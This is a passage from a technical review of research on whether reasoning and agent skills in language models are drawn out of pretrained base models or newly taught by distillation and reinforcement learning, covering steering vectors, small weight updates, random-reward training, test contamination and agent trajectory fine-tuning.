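The paper concluded that models acquire most reasoning mechanisms in pretraining and that later training teaches them when to use each one. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, adopted this view. But in the paper's own control experiments, timing mattered less than the title suggests. With QwQ on MATH500, the general vector alone raised the score from 63.4% to 76.8%, more than half of the 23-point gap. Adding category vectors at random moments gave 77.8%, and adding them at the right moments gave 84.4%, so correct timing accounted for about 7 points of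 the gap.

### Does steering bring in outside information?

Venhoff and colleagues trained the vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's text, so the vectors could carry something from that model into the base model. The researchers argue that 15 vectors can't contain suitable outputs for hundreds of different problems. That rules out stored answers, but the vectors could still contain a general method. Fifteen vectors of 5,120 numbers each take up about 150 kilobytes at two bytes per number, which is about 280 times the size of the program that raised Olmo3-32B's score on GSM8K to 72.2%.

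A bigger problem is that the reasoning model takes part in every solution, by determining the category and then choosing among the candidate tokens. If it chose among eight candidates at 12% of the positions in a 1,000-token solution, it could supply up to 360 bits, while an AIME answer takes only about 10 to specify. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with inserted tokens shows how much a few choices can matter. In a control that partly addresses this problem, random vectors replaced the category vectors, and the hybrid scored 77.2%, hardly more than with the general vector alone. Choosing among arbitrary alternatives therefore added little, unless the random vectors were too weak to produce many alternatives.

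A later version of the paper considerably weakens the case for distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues changed the training method and added models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. The new hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for these models, but only about 11% for the distilled ones. The revision also describes QwQ, the source of the 91% result, as trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

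The distilled pairs did worse even though the program intervened more often, steering 12–23% of tokens on MATH500 compared with 5–12% for the reinforcement learning pairs. For the 14-billion-parameter distilled pair, 82% of the interventions used the vector for restating the problem, which probably doesn't help much with solving it.

Distillation may add mechanisms the base model lacks, while reinforcement learning mostly uses existing ones, which would agree with Yue and colleagues' pass@k results. But steering can also fail for other reasons. Reinforcement learning reinforces text the model wrote, so the result is probably closer to the base model's usual style than a teacher's long monologue is. The researchers also cut off the reasoning text for training at 2,048 tokens, and distilled models often write much more than that. The 11% is therefore a lower bound on what the base model could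 do.

The new method also makes the successes somewhat harder to interpret. It trains the vectors only at tokens where the base model's first choice differs from the reasoning model's text, and it adds a small network that sets the strength of each intervention. For a 32-billion-parameter model, that network has about 2.6 million parameters, so the new method could introduce more outside information than the first version.

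### Does the base model know when to backtrack?

A vector computed from the base model's activations avoids some of these problems, because it isn't trained to produce a particular text. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made from it by distillation.

Both models processed the same 300 traces, which the distilled model had written. Each model's steering vector came from its activations about 8 to 13 tokens before the distilled model backtracked. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and two random directions would score close to 0.

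| Vector computed from | Added to the distilled model | Added to the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | More backtracking | No backtracking |
| Distilled model | More backtracking | No backtracking |

The base-derived vector worked about as well in the distilled model as the distilled model's own. It didn't simply make the word "Wait" more likely, so it seems to represent something more abstract. This supports elicitation, because part of what triggers backtracking existed before distillation. But the high similarity is less surprising given that the distilled model is a modified copy of the base model and both were processing the same text.

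The right-hand column supports the view that distillation teaches new skill. The base model didn't backtrack even with the signal amplified, so distillation must have added a link between the signal and the behavior. Representing the signal is useful to a base model even if it doesn't act on it, because recognizing when a writer is about to have second thoughts helps it predict text, and these traces were full of such moments.

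Neither conclusion is very secure. Ward and colleagues measured backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm", but a base model might use other words when it backtracks. The direction was also active throughout the traces, often where no backtracking followed. Random noise also made the distilled model write "Wait" more often. The researchers describe the result as an existence proof from a single model.

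*From Outcome to Representation* (2026) reports another case of reuse, involving neurons that matter for reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. Strengthening the same neurons in DeepSeek's distilled model of that size improved its reasoning scores, so distillation had kept these neurons useful, though it may have made others useful too.

### What distillation changes

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) studied these changes directly in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* by comparing Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek's distilled version of it. They trained small networks to reproduce the difference between the two models in the part of each layer that processes each token separately. Each network consists of features that are inactive most of the time, and researchers can interpret a feature by looking at the text that activates it.

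About 48% of the features responded to ordinary language, 37% to technical content in mathematics, science and code, and only 8.6% to distinctive reasoning behaviors. Hu and colleagues suggest that distillation may increase subject knowledge more than it teaches reasoning. That would support the view that distillation teaches something new, but the evidence is weak. A feature that responds to algebra shows that the distilled model processes algebra differently, but the model may not know more algebra. The traces were also full of technical content, so many features would respond to it anyway.

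Their result on hesitation is stronger. About 5,600 features, or 2.4% of the total, controlled words such as "wait". Removing these features cut the length of responses by more than half without lowering accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Much of the visible hesitation was therefore unnecessary for solving the problems, which fits Li, Cao and colleagues' finding that models learn nearly as well from traces without such words.

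The style of reasoning can also transfer without the ability. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) distilled several teachers into students with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, using adapters that could change each layer's output in 16 directions. About 5 to 8 of these directions carried the long, reflective style. Removing them cut the use of words such as "wait" to between 0.2% and 10% of its former level. When the researchers added these directions at double strength to students trained on short answers, the students began to write reflectively but rarely finished a solution. Most of the distilled students scored lower than they had before distillation, so the experiment shows only where the reflective style is stored.

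### How small can an update be?

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, limited how much distillation could change a model by training only rank-1 adapters, the smallest standard kind, on the 1,000 R1 traces behind s1.1. Each adapter computes a single number from the input to one of the model's matrices and adds a fixed direction, scaled by that number, to that matrix's output. They used 448 adapters in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model. The adapters recovered 73% of the gain from full fine-tuning on AIME 2024, 86% on MATH500 and 90% on GPQA Diamond.

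Other groups used RLVR. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, trained one steering vector per layer and left the rest of the model unchanged. Morris and colleagues went down to 13 numbers, which control how strongly to apply fixed random recombinations of the main directions in the model's own matrices. All three studies tested their models on MATH500:

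| Study | Training | Starting model | Numbers trained | Before (%) | Small update (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues | Distillation | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Under 10 million | 83.4 | 91.0 | 92.2 |
| Sinii and colleagues | RLVR | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 131,000 | 32.5 | 50.8 | 52.4 |
| Sinii and colleagues | RLVR | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43,000 | 28.7 | 65.3 | 70.4 |
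| Morris and colleagues | RLVR | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 196 | 64.6 | 76.6 | 78.2 |
| Morris and colleagues | RLVR | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 78.2 |

Some of these gains may have little to do with reasoning. Sinii and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the model put it in a box, and one of their base models went from 0.6% to 73.8% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Since such a small change raised the score so much, the model had probably been failing on format.

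In a follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a single vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, it closed over half of the gap between the base model and full RLVR training. The vector mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised the base model's score by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. A single word can hardly teach a model mathematics, so this part of the RLVR gain was clearly elicitation. The effect was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the word was "Step".

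Morris and colleagues similarly explain their own result by suggesting that the model may already store the knowledge it needs, so training only has to change its style, for example by making its answers longer. They also found that larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best scores, and that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many as Llama models. Both findings suggest that the starting model supplies most of the ability. On AIME 2024, a harder test, training the 13 parameters raised the score from 3.3% to 16.0%, compared with 20.0% for full fine-tuning.

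### Does a small change mean the ability was already there?

A small change to a model shows that the ability was already there if the change is small enough in bits, as Morris and colleagues' 13 numbers clearly are. Sinii and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their per-layer vectors, but they have to assume that a vector can only amplify what the network already contains. That assumption is plausible but unproven, since later layers process the altered activations and may compute something new from them.

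The rank-1 result is much weaker evidence. The adapters' 0.03% of parameters still amounts to nearly 10 million, almost one for each of the roughly 10 million tokens in the training set, so they could have stored a good deal of new skill. Distillation may also need that capacity. When Morris and colleagues trained only 120 parameters, fine-tuning on worked answers brought the model to 84% on GSM8K, compared with 95% for RLVR. Fine-tuning worked best with at least a million parameters. But it also stores irrelevant details, so a large update doesn't prove that the model learned a new skill either.

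A small change can also greatly affect which problems a model solves. Suppose a model can check an answer and try a second method, but never does either without being told. A change of a few bytes that makes it do both could let it solve problems on which a thousand ordinary attempts had failed. The missing link in the backtracking study may be a change of this kind, but nobody has measured how many bits it takes to supply it.

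The internal evidence for elicitation is therefore stronger for RLVR than for distillation. A direct test of distillation would be to train a student on long reasoning traces while limiting the update to its weights to a few hundred bytes. If the student still made most of its usual gain on hard problems, it could not have learned much from the traces.

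## Where does a base model's hidden ability come from?

Even when a gain clearly comes from elicitation, it isn't clear how the starting model got the ability. It may have come from the amount of pretraining, or from a small, well-chosen part of the data. That part may also contain solutions written by a stronger model. In that case the latent ability is itself the result of earlier distillation, and drawing it out later takes little training only because the model already learned it from those solutions.

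### Model-written text in the training data

The Allen Institute for AI gives an unusually full account of its training data. According to Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, the institute pretrained its Olmo 3 models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and then mid-trained them on 100 billion more:

| Mid-training text | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|
| Synthetic mathematics | 19.2 |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 13.9 |
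| Synthetic Python code | 10.0 |
| Synthetic reasoning traces | 8.3 |
| Synthetic instruction examples | 6.1 |
| Other code | 10.0 |
| Web pages and scientific papers | 32.4 |

More than half of this text is synthetic, which usually means another language model wrote or rewrote it. The traces come partly from QwQ, Gemini and Nvidia's Nemotron models. There are about 3.3 million of them, compared with 1,000 in the s1 set, but they make up only about 0.14% of all the tokens the model was trained on. Ettinger and colleagues included them to prepare the model for later training. If someone fine-tuned the Olmo 3 base model on a thousand traces and its scores jumped, the gain could well count as elicitation, even though the model had learned to reason at length from other models a few weeks earlier.

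Alibaba has not released the training data for its Qwen models, but its Qwen3 report describes using Qwen2.5 models to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, and code. The company used Qwen2 models similarly for Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024, before open reasoning models such as R1 existed, so it can't have learned from their traces. Its training data probably included many short worked solutions, which would explain why Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct knew so much mathematics but hardly ever reasoned at length until Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned it.

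### Why Qwen improved and Llama didn't

Models of the same size can respond very differently to the same training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on the number game Countdown with identical reinforcement learning. Both models began with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

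The researchers looked for four behaviors in the models' responses: checking a result, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backward from the target. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. A 70-billion-parameter Llama showed them more often than the smaller Llama but still rarely backtracked.

To test whether these behaviors caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 1,000 Countdown solutions that displayed them, and fine-tuned Llama on these before reinforcement learning. Llama then did as well as Qwen or better. When they replaced the reasoning with placeholder text of the same length, Llama stayed at about 30–35%. Solutions that displayed the behaviors but reached wrong answers worked just as well as correct ones, much as wrong traces did for Li, Cao and colleagues. Llama could evidently already do the arithmetic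 the game requires but did not tend to search for solutions.

In a second experiment, the researchers put the behaviors into pretraining text. They selected mathematical web pages that contained these behaviors, had Qwen2.5-32B rewrite each page as a question, a line of thought and an answer, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of this text. After reinforcement learning, this Llama also matched Qwen. A control version, trained on the same amount of rewritten text with few of the behaviors, improved much less, so Qwen's writing style alone doesn't explain the improvement.

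That extra pretraining took about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, which is negligible. But the experiment is also a small distillation, because a model ten times Llama's size wrote the text and was instructed to include the behaviors. Ordinary web text would have been a poor substitute, since backtracking and checking were uncommon in the 200,000 documents the researchers sampled from two collections of mathematical web pages.

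### Mid-training Llama on mathematics

Countdown needs little mathematical knowledge. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had to train Llama on far more text to prepare it for school and competition problems. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to Llama-3.2-3B, the model typically wrote an empty answer box, then repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. So before reinforcement learning, they mid-trained it on 200 billion tokens, mostly from mathematical web pages, and then trained several versions on another 20 billion each. In the version discussed below, traces from DeepSeek's reasoning model made up 30% of the last 20 billion.

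| Model, before reinforcement learning | GSM8K (%) | MATH500 (%) | OlympiadBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.5 | 7.4 | 2.1 |
| After 200 billion tokens | 56.0 | 22.4 | 3.4 |
| After 20 billion more, with traces | 56.1 | 25.8 | 4.7 |

After reinforcement learning, the last of these models performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B. The 220 billion extra tokens are a little over 1% of the 18 trillion used in Qwen2.5's pretraining. Training a model of this size on those extra tokens takes about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

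Both the choice and the amount of text mattered. In shorter runs of 20 billion tokens, one collection of mathematical web pages greatly improved the results of later reinforcement learning, while another brought only marginal gains. Checkpoints after 70 billion and 100 billion tokens scored about the same on ordinary tests before reinforcement learning, but the 100-billion-token checkpoint did better afterward.

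This partly supports the idea that a little good data can replace a lot of pretraining compute, but larger models were used in both stages. DeepSeek's model wrote the traces, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had cleaned up the web pages that made up nearly three-quarters of the first stage. Wang and colleagues list a recipe that doesn't distil from strong reasoning models as future work.

### Random rewards

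Qwen's pretraining can affect results so strongly that the reward hardly matters. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, replacing the usual reward for correct answers with progressively worse substitutes. The model scored 49.4% on MATH500 before this training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
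| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (rewards assigned at random) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo2 models mostly gained nothing from random or wrong rewards, or got worse.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can move a token's probability, typically to within 20% of its earlier value. Without clipping, random rewards should cancel out, because they push a probability up as often as down. Once a probability has fallen by more than 20%, the rule blocks further decreases but still allows increases. Once it has risen by more than 20%, the rule blocks further increases but still allows decreases. For a token with probability 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit applies, so the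 token becomes more likely on average, and training strengthens whatever the model already tends to do.

In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such tendency was to write Python code while solving a problem, even though it could not run the code. It did this in 65% of its responses and got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the rest, but only 28.0% fits the overall score.) Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of responses with code to about 95%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without training, but the same opening cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by more than half.

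Much of the gain may also come from an understated baseline. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same group reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including this one, and found that most reported starting scores well below the official or standardized ones. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when tested properly.

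Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), however, argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the gains, and that a stronger model suffers less from random rewards because fewer of its responses are wrong. On either account, a large gain for a Qwen model is weak evidence about the training method until someone has tried the same method on another model family. The February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* warns that such gains need not reflect any real improvement in capability.

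### Memorized test problems

Qwen2.5's training data may also have included some of the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of a problem's text and counted how often the models reproduced the rest word for word.

| Model | MATH500 (%) | AMC (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | LiveMathBench, May 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
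| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6 | 42.2 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 33.7 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH500 problems when the last 40% of each problem's text was missing. It could not do this on tests released after the model, which is hard to explain except by memorization.

Possible memorization weakens several arguments for elicitation. If a base model has memorized an answer, it will probably produce it at least once in a few hundred attempts, so the problem will count as within its ability under pass@k. Yue and colleagues read the working by hand, which rules out lucky guesses but not recall, because a memorized solution contains sound working too. The objection applies less to their comparisons on Llama and on recent programming problems, and to Wen and colleagues' results on AIME 2025.

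The gains from distillation are fairly robust, and memorized answers can't explain the gain on AIME 2025. In Ettinger and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 13.4%, while s1.1, the version trained on a thousand of R1's traces, scored 50.0%.

Wu and colleagues think that memorization also explains the random-reward results. They generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, eventually beyond the best of 16 attempts by the starting model, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that random rewards lead Qwen2.5 to retrieve memorized answers. But Wu's problems were long calculations with decimals, which differ from MATH500 in more ways than being unseen, and the model may have had no useful habit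 on them for random rewards to strengthen. A review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

### When the ability appears

The best evidence on whether the amount or the choice of data matters more comes from a single model at different points in its training. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took saved versions of OLMo-2-7B and gave each 500 steps of reinforcement learning on newly generated arithmetic word problems.

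After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, rewarding correct answers raised the score by an average of 0.4 points. After 462 billion tokens, the best run reached only 8.5%. After 3.9 trillion tokens, the model started at 2.5%, but the same reward training added an average of 79.5 points. The pretraining data were mostly web text throughout, so the amount of pretraining seems to have made the difference. The starting score was a poor predictor of the gain, as two versions that both began at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs.

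Random rewards did little for any version of the model from before mid-training, the stage when the developers switched to selected, more task-focused data. Only 5 billion tokens into mid-training, random rewards produced an average gain of 26.8 points. Because the problems were new, memorization can't fully explain these gains.

The random-reward result is much less reliable than the one for correct rewards. Four of the eight runs produced nearly all of that gain, and across twelve versions from mid-training the average effect ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. Ettinger and colleagues saw no gain when they trained Olmo 3 with random rewards as a check for contamination, but Mao and colleagues report large gains for Olmo 3 late in mid-training. The two groups used different problems, which may explain the difference.

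Mao and colleagues also trained two versions of the model, the last from before mid-training and the first from after it began, on the same responses with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the responses, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later version gained 13.7. A small amount of selected data had therefore changed how much the model gained from identical training.

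### Controlling every stage

Even with OLMo, nobody knows exactly which skills the web text contained. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating all their data. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

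In the first experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning then made the model more reliable on problems of that length but didn't raise pass@128. It raised pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42 points, but only when the reinforcement learning problems were slightly harder than those in pretraining. Similarly, in earlier RLVR studies, models learned to solve new problems mainly when they could already solve somewhat shorter ones.

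The second experiment varied the pretraining data while keeping the amount fixed. The problems came in two settings with different stories but the same arithmetic. Pretraining problems from the first setting had up to 20 operations, while any from the second had only two. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up none of the pretraining data, or only 0.1%, the model failed to transfer its skill to that setting. At 1%, or about 100 million tokens, it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations.

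In the third, the researchers divided a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and reinforcement learning. Mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems. Mid-training here meant predicting the text of worked solutions to problems with 11 to 14 operations. This is the same procedure as fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions, except that a program wrote the solutions, so mid-training and distillation differ mainly in when they happen.

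These models are tiny and were trained only on word problems, so the 1% threshold may not apply to models in practical use. The Llama results are consistent with the more general finding that a small share of the data can determine what later training achieves.

### Compute, data and earlier teachers

The amount of pretraining matters. OLMo-2 needed trillions of tokens of pretraining before rewards for correct answers could teach it arithmetic word problems, and Llama had already been through a long pretraining when Gandhi and colleagues improved it with 8.3 million tokens. Small additions of data seem to make existing skills usable in later training, but there is no sign that they could replace those skills.

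Above that level, differences between models of similar size seem to depend more on the choice of data. Llama matched a Qwen model of the same size after training on 220 billion extra tokens of mostly mathematical text. The choice of data could also explain the gap between Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5 after training on the LIMO traces, though that comparison can't separate the effect of better data from that of more compute.

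Nobody has measured how much of the effect of good data comes from earlier distillation, but it could be large. The 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 with full reasoning training scored 80.6% on AIME 2024, against 80.8% for Qwen3-32B, after about a sixth as much pretraining. Traces from QwQ helped it reach that score, and Alibaba had built QwQ on Qwen2.5-32B, which was pretrained on 18 trillion tokens. Some of the compute that Olmo 3 appears to save therefore went into training its teachers, and Olmo 3's own training FLOP count doesn't include it.

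## Do the findings hold for agents?

Almost all the experiments so far used problems that a model solves in a single response. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It takes an action, such as running a command or clicking a link, reads the result and chooses its next action. To fix a bug, for example, an agent might search the code, edit a file, run the tests, read the error message and edit again. Researchers call the record of actions and results a trajectory. They usually score only the outcome, so one bad step can make the whole attempt fail if the agent never repairs it. But an agent also gets feedback as it works, such as a failed test, which a model answering in a single response doesn't get.

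The elicitation view is harder to support for agents, because the base model may have less latent ability to draw out. The web contains plenty of worked mathematics, but pretraining data usually contain almost no agent interactions, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026).

### How errors add up over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, the steps are independent, and it never repairs a mistake. It then completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. For a task of 50 steps:

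| Success per step (%) | Success on the whole task (%) | At least one success in 128 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| 90 | 0.5 | 48 |
| 95 | 7.7 | over 99.9 |
| 99 | 60.5 | over 99.9 |

If an agent's success rate per step rises from 95% to 99%, it goes from nearly always failing the task to usually succeeding, without learning any new kind of step. A rise from 80% to 99% would even make the task look newly solvable at 128 samples. The same difficulty arose with Yuan and colleagues' nested string functions, and it affects any long agent task.

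Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to get the length of task that an agent completes with probability $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

With $s = 0.5$, that is about 14 steps at 95% per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%.

Neither assumption holds for real agents. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then asked them to look up one word's number per turn and add it to a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. Reasoning models largely avoided this. DeepSeek-V3, answering without writing out its steps, couldn't manage four additions in one turn, while R1, which DeepSeek built from the same base model,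 managed over 100. The task needs only looking up and adding, so R1's advantage can hardly come from new knowledge.

Repairing mistakes has the opposite effect. An agent that gets a share $p$ of its steps right and repairs a share $r$ of its wrong steps has an effective success rate per step of $p + (1-p)r$. If $p$ is 95% and $r$ is 80%, this rate is 99%, which raises the agent's success on the 50-step task from 8% to 61%.

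It isn't clear how well the constant-risk formula describes longer practical tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, calculated that if the risk of failure were constant, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time would be about a third of the length at which they succeed 50% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, found that it was a quarter to a sixth of that length. Ord has since concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the same pattern could appear if the risk were constant within each task but some tasks were harder than others.

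### LIMI and its 78 demonstrations

In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied the "less is more" idea behind LIMO to agents. They chose 78 tasks, 60 from the actual work of developers and researchers and 18 based on code changes on GitHub. Four PhD students worked through the tasks with GPT-5, repeating each until it succeeded. The team then fine-tuned GLM-4.5, an open model with 355 billion parameters from the Chinese company Zhipu, on the resulting trajectories.

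Its score on AgencyBench, a set of ten long programming and research tasks, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. Fine-tuning the same model on 10,000 trajectories from a public dataset brought it only to 47.8%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that agents need carefully chosen demonstrations and not abundant ones. (They advertise a 53.7% improvement over the larger dataset, which is a relative figure. The difference is about 26 points.)

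The training set has only 78 trajectories, but they average 42,400 tokens each, so it contains about 3.3 million tokens, roughly 70% as many as the s1 set.

GLM-4.5 had also already been trained as an agent. Zhipu's report, *GLM-4.5* (2025), describes mid-training on code repositories and large-scale synthetic agent trajectories. Zhipu then used reinforcement learning to train specialist models, including one for agent tasks such as web search and software engineering. It fine-tuned the main model on millions of samples from these specialists, which included tool use and coding projects. Before LIMI, the model solved 64.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues that an agent has to fix, and 70.1% of TAU-Bench, a test of tool use in customer service. LIMI is therefore decent evidence that a few demonstrations can redirect a heavily trained agent, but it provides hardly any evidence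 about what pretraining alone supplies.

Some of the gain probably came from learning to use SII CLI, the command-line program in which both the demonstrations and AgencyBench ran. GLM-4.5 seems to have handled it badly. On seven other benchmarks, GLM-4.5 averaged 48.7% without the program and 42.1% with it. After LIMI training, those averages were about 50% and 45.6%, so the improvement outside AgencyBench was small. (The paper's higher average with the program, 57.2%, includes AgencyBench.) The training and test tasks may also overlap. The paper's example of a demonstration is a request to build a Gomoku game in five stages, and one of the ten test tasks is to build one with much the same features.

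The failure of the 10,000 trajectories is also weaker evidence than it seems. They came from a different source and involved different tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quantity.

### Training on thousands of trajectories

Developers who start from models with less agent training have generally used much more data. These are results on SWE-bench Verified:

| Starting model | Trajectories | Teacher | Before (%) | After (%) |
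|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 5,016 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.3 | 40.2 |
| Kimi-Dev, 72B | the same 5,016 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32B | 313,000 | Qwen3-Coder-480B | – | 62.2 |

The first row combines scores from *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) with the trajectory count from *Kimi-Dev* (2025). The second row also comes from *Kimi-Dev*, and the third comes from *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026). There, 300,000 of the trajectories came from a teacher that could read and edit code but not run it, and only 13,000 from one that could run it.

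Training on five thousand trajectories nearly tripled the first student's score, and a similar student trained on the much larger set scored 22 points higher than that. The teachers differed, so the 22-point gap can't be attributed to data quantity alone. Still, these results don't suggest that software agents stop improving after a few hundred examples.

The pattern is similar for agents that use websites. Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models on 2,322 successful trajectories from Gemini 3 Pro. The 9-billion-parameter student went from 31.0% to 41.5% on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on six websites. When trained on 285 trajectories, it reached only 32.0%. The 4-billion-parameter student gained 11 points from the full set, about as much as the 9-billion one, but the 2-billion one gained only 6 and finished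 at 9.2%.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) also found that adding data helped more than filtering it for quality. Doubling a set of 500 coding trajectories reduced the loss about 18 times as much as filtering. But the study measured loss, not completed tasks, and Lù and Reddy found that training loss was a poor predictor of their agents' success.

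Demonstrations can make up for a weak student when the tasks are narrow enough. *Learning to Act with Task Progress* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 404 demonstrations, and it completed 72.4% of unseen tasks, compared with 88.1% for its teacher. The paper also cites an earlier agent with 345 million parameters that reached 95% with 3,553 expert demonstrations. A model that small can't have had much latent ability as an agent, so this is one of the better signs that demonstrations can teach new skill, though the tasks were much narrower than software engineering.

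Several developers now include agent trajectories in mid-training, and *daVinci-Dev* (2026) argues that this stage needs large and diverse agent data. How much mid-training helps depends on the fine-tuning that follows. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia gave the same fine-tuning to a base model and to a mid-trained version of it. The mid-training made little difference on Nvidia's standard software-agent setup. The base model became a good agent even though it had seen almost no agent interactions before fine-tuning. But the fine-tuning used 33 billion tokens, about 10,000 times the size of the LIMI set, so it could have taught the model new skills rather than drawn out latent ability.

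### Sampling agents many times

Agents fail many tasks that they can sometimes solve. After fine-tuning, Kimi-Dev solved 48.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with one attempt and 74.0% at least once in ten attempts. To find out whether training also extends what an agent can do, researchers have to sample it repeatedly before training too.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on 200 questions and fine-tuned another on worked trajectories for the same questions. The models could use a search tool. The most interesting test questions needed two searches in sequence. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the agent must first find out who directed it. The models got 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt.

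| Model | Solved with one attempt (%) | Solved at least once in 64 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.3 | 77 |
| After reinforcement learning | 33.5 | 81 |
| After fine-tuning | – | 73 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands an agent's abilities and that fine-tuning shrinks them. The first conclusion is based on five questions gained and one lost, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time. There is stronger evidence that the two trained models differ. Nine questions were solvable only after reinforcement learning and one only after fine-tuning, a split that would happen by chance about 2% of the time. The researchers built the fine-tuning trajectories from the dataset's annotations rather than from a stronger model's work. Training on them cut the number of different search sequences per question from about 40 to 15.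 Trajectories from a stronger model, including its wrong turns and corrections, might not have had this effect.

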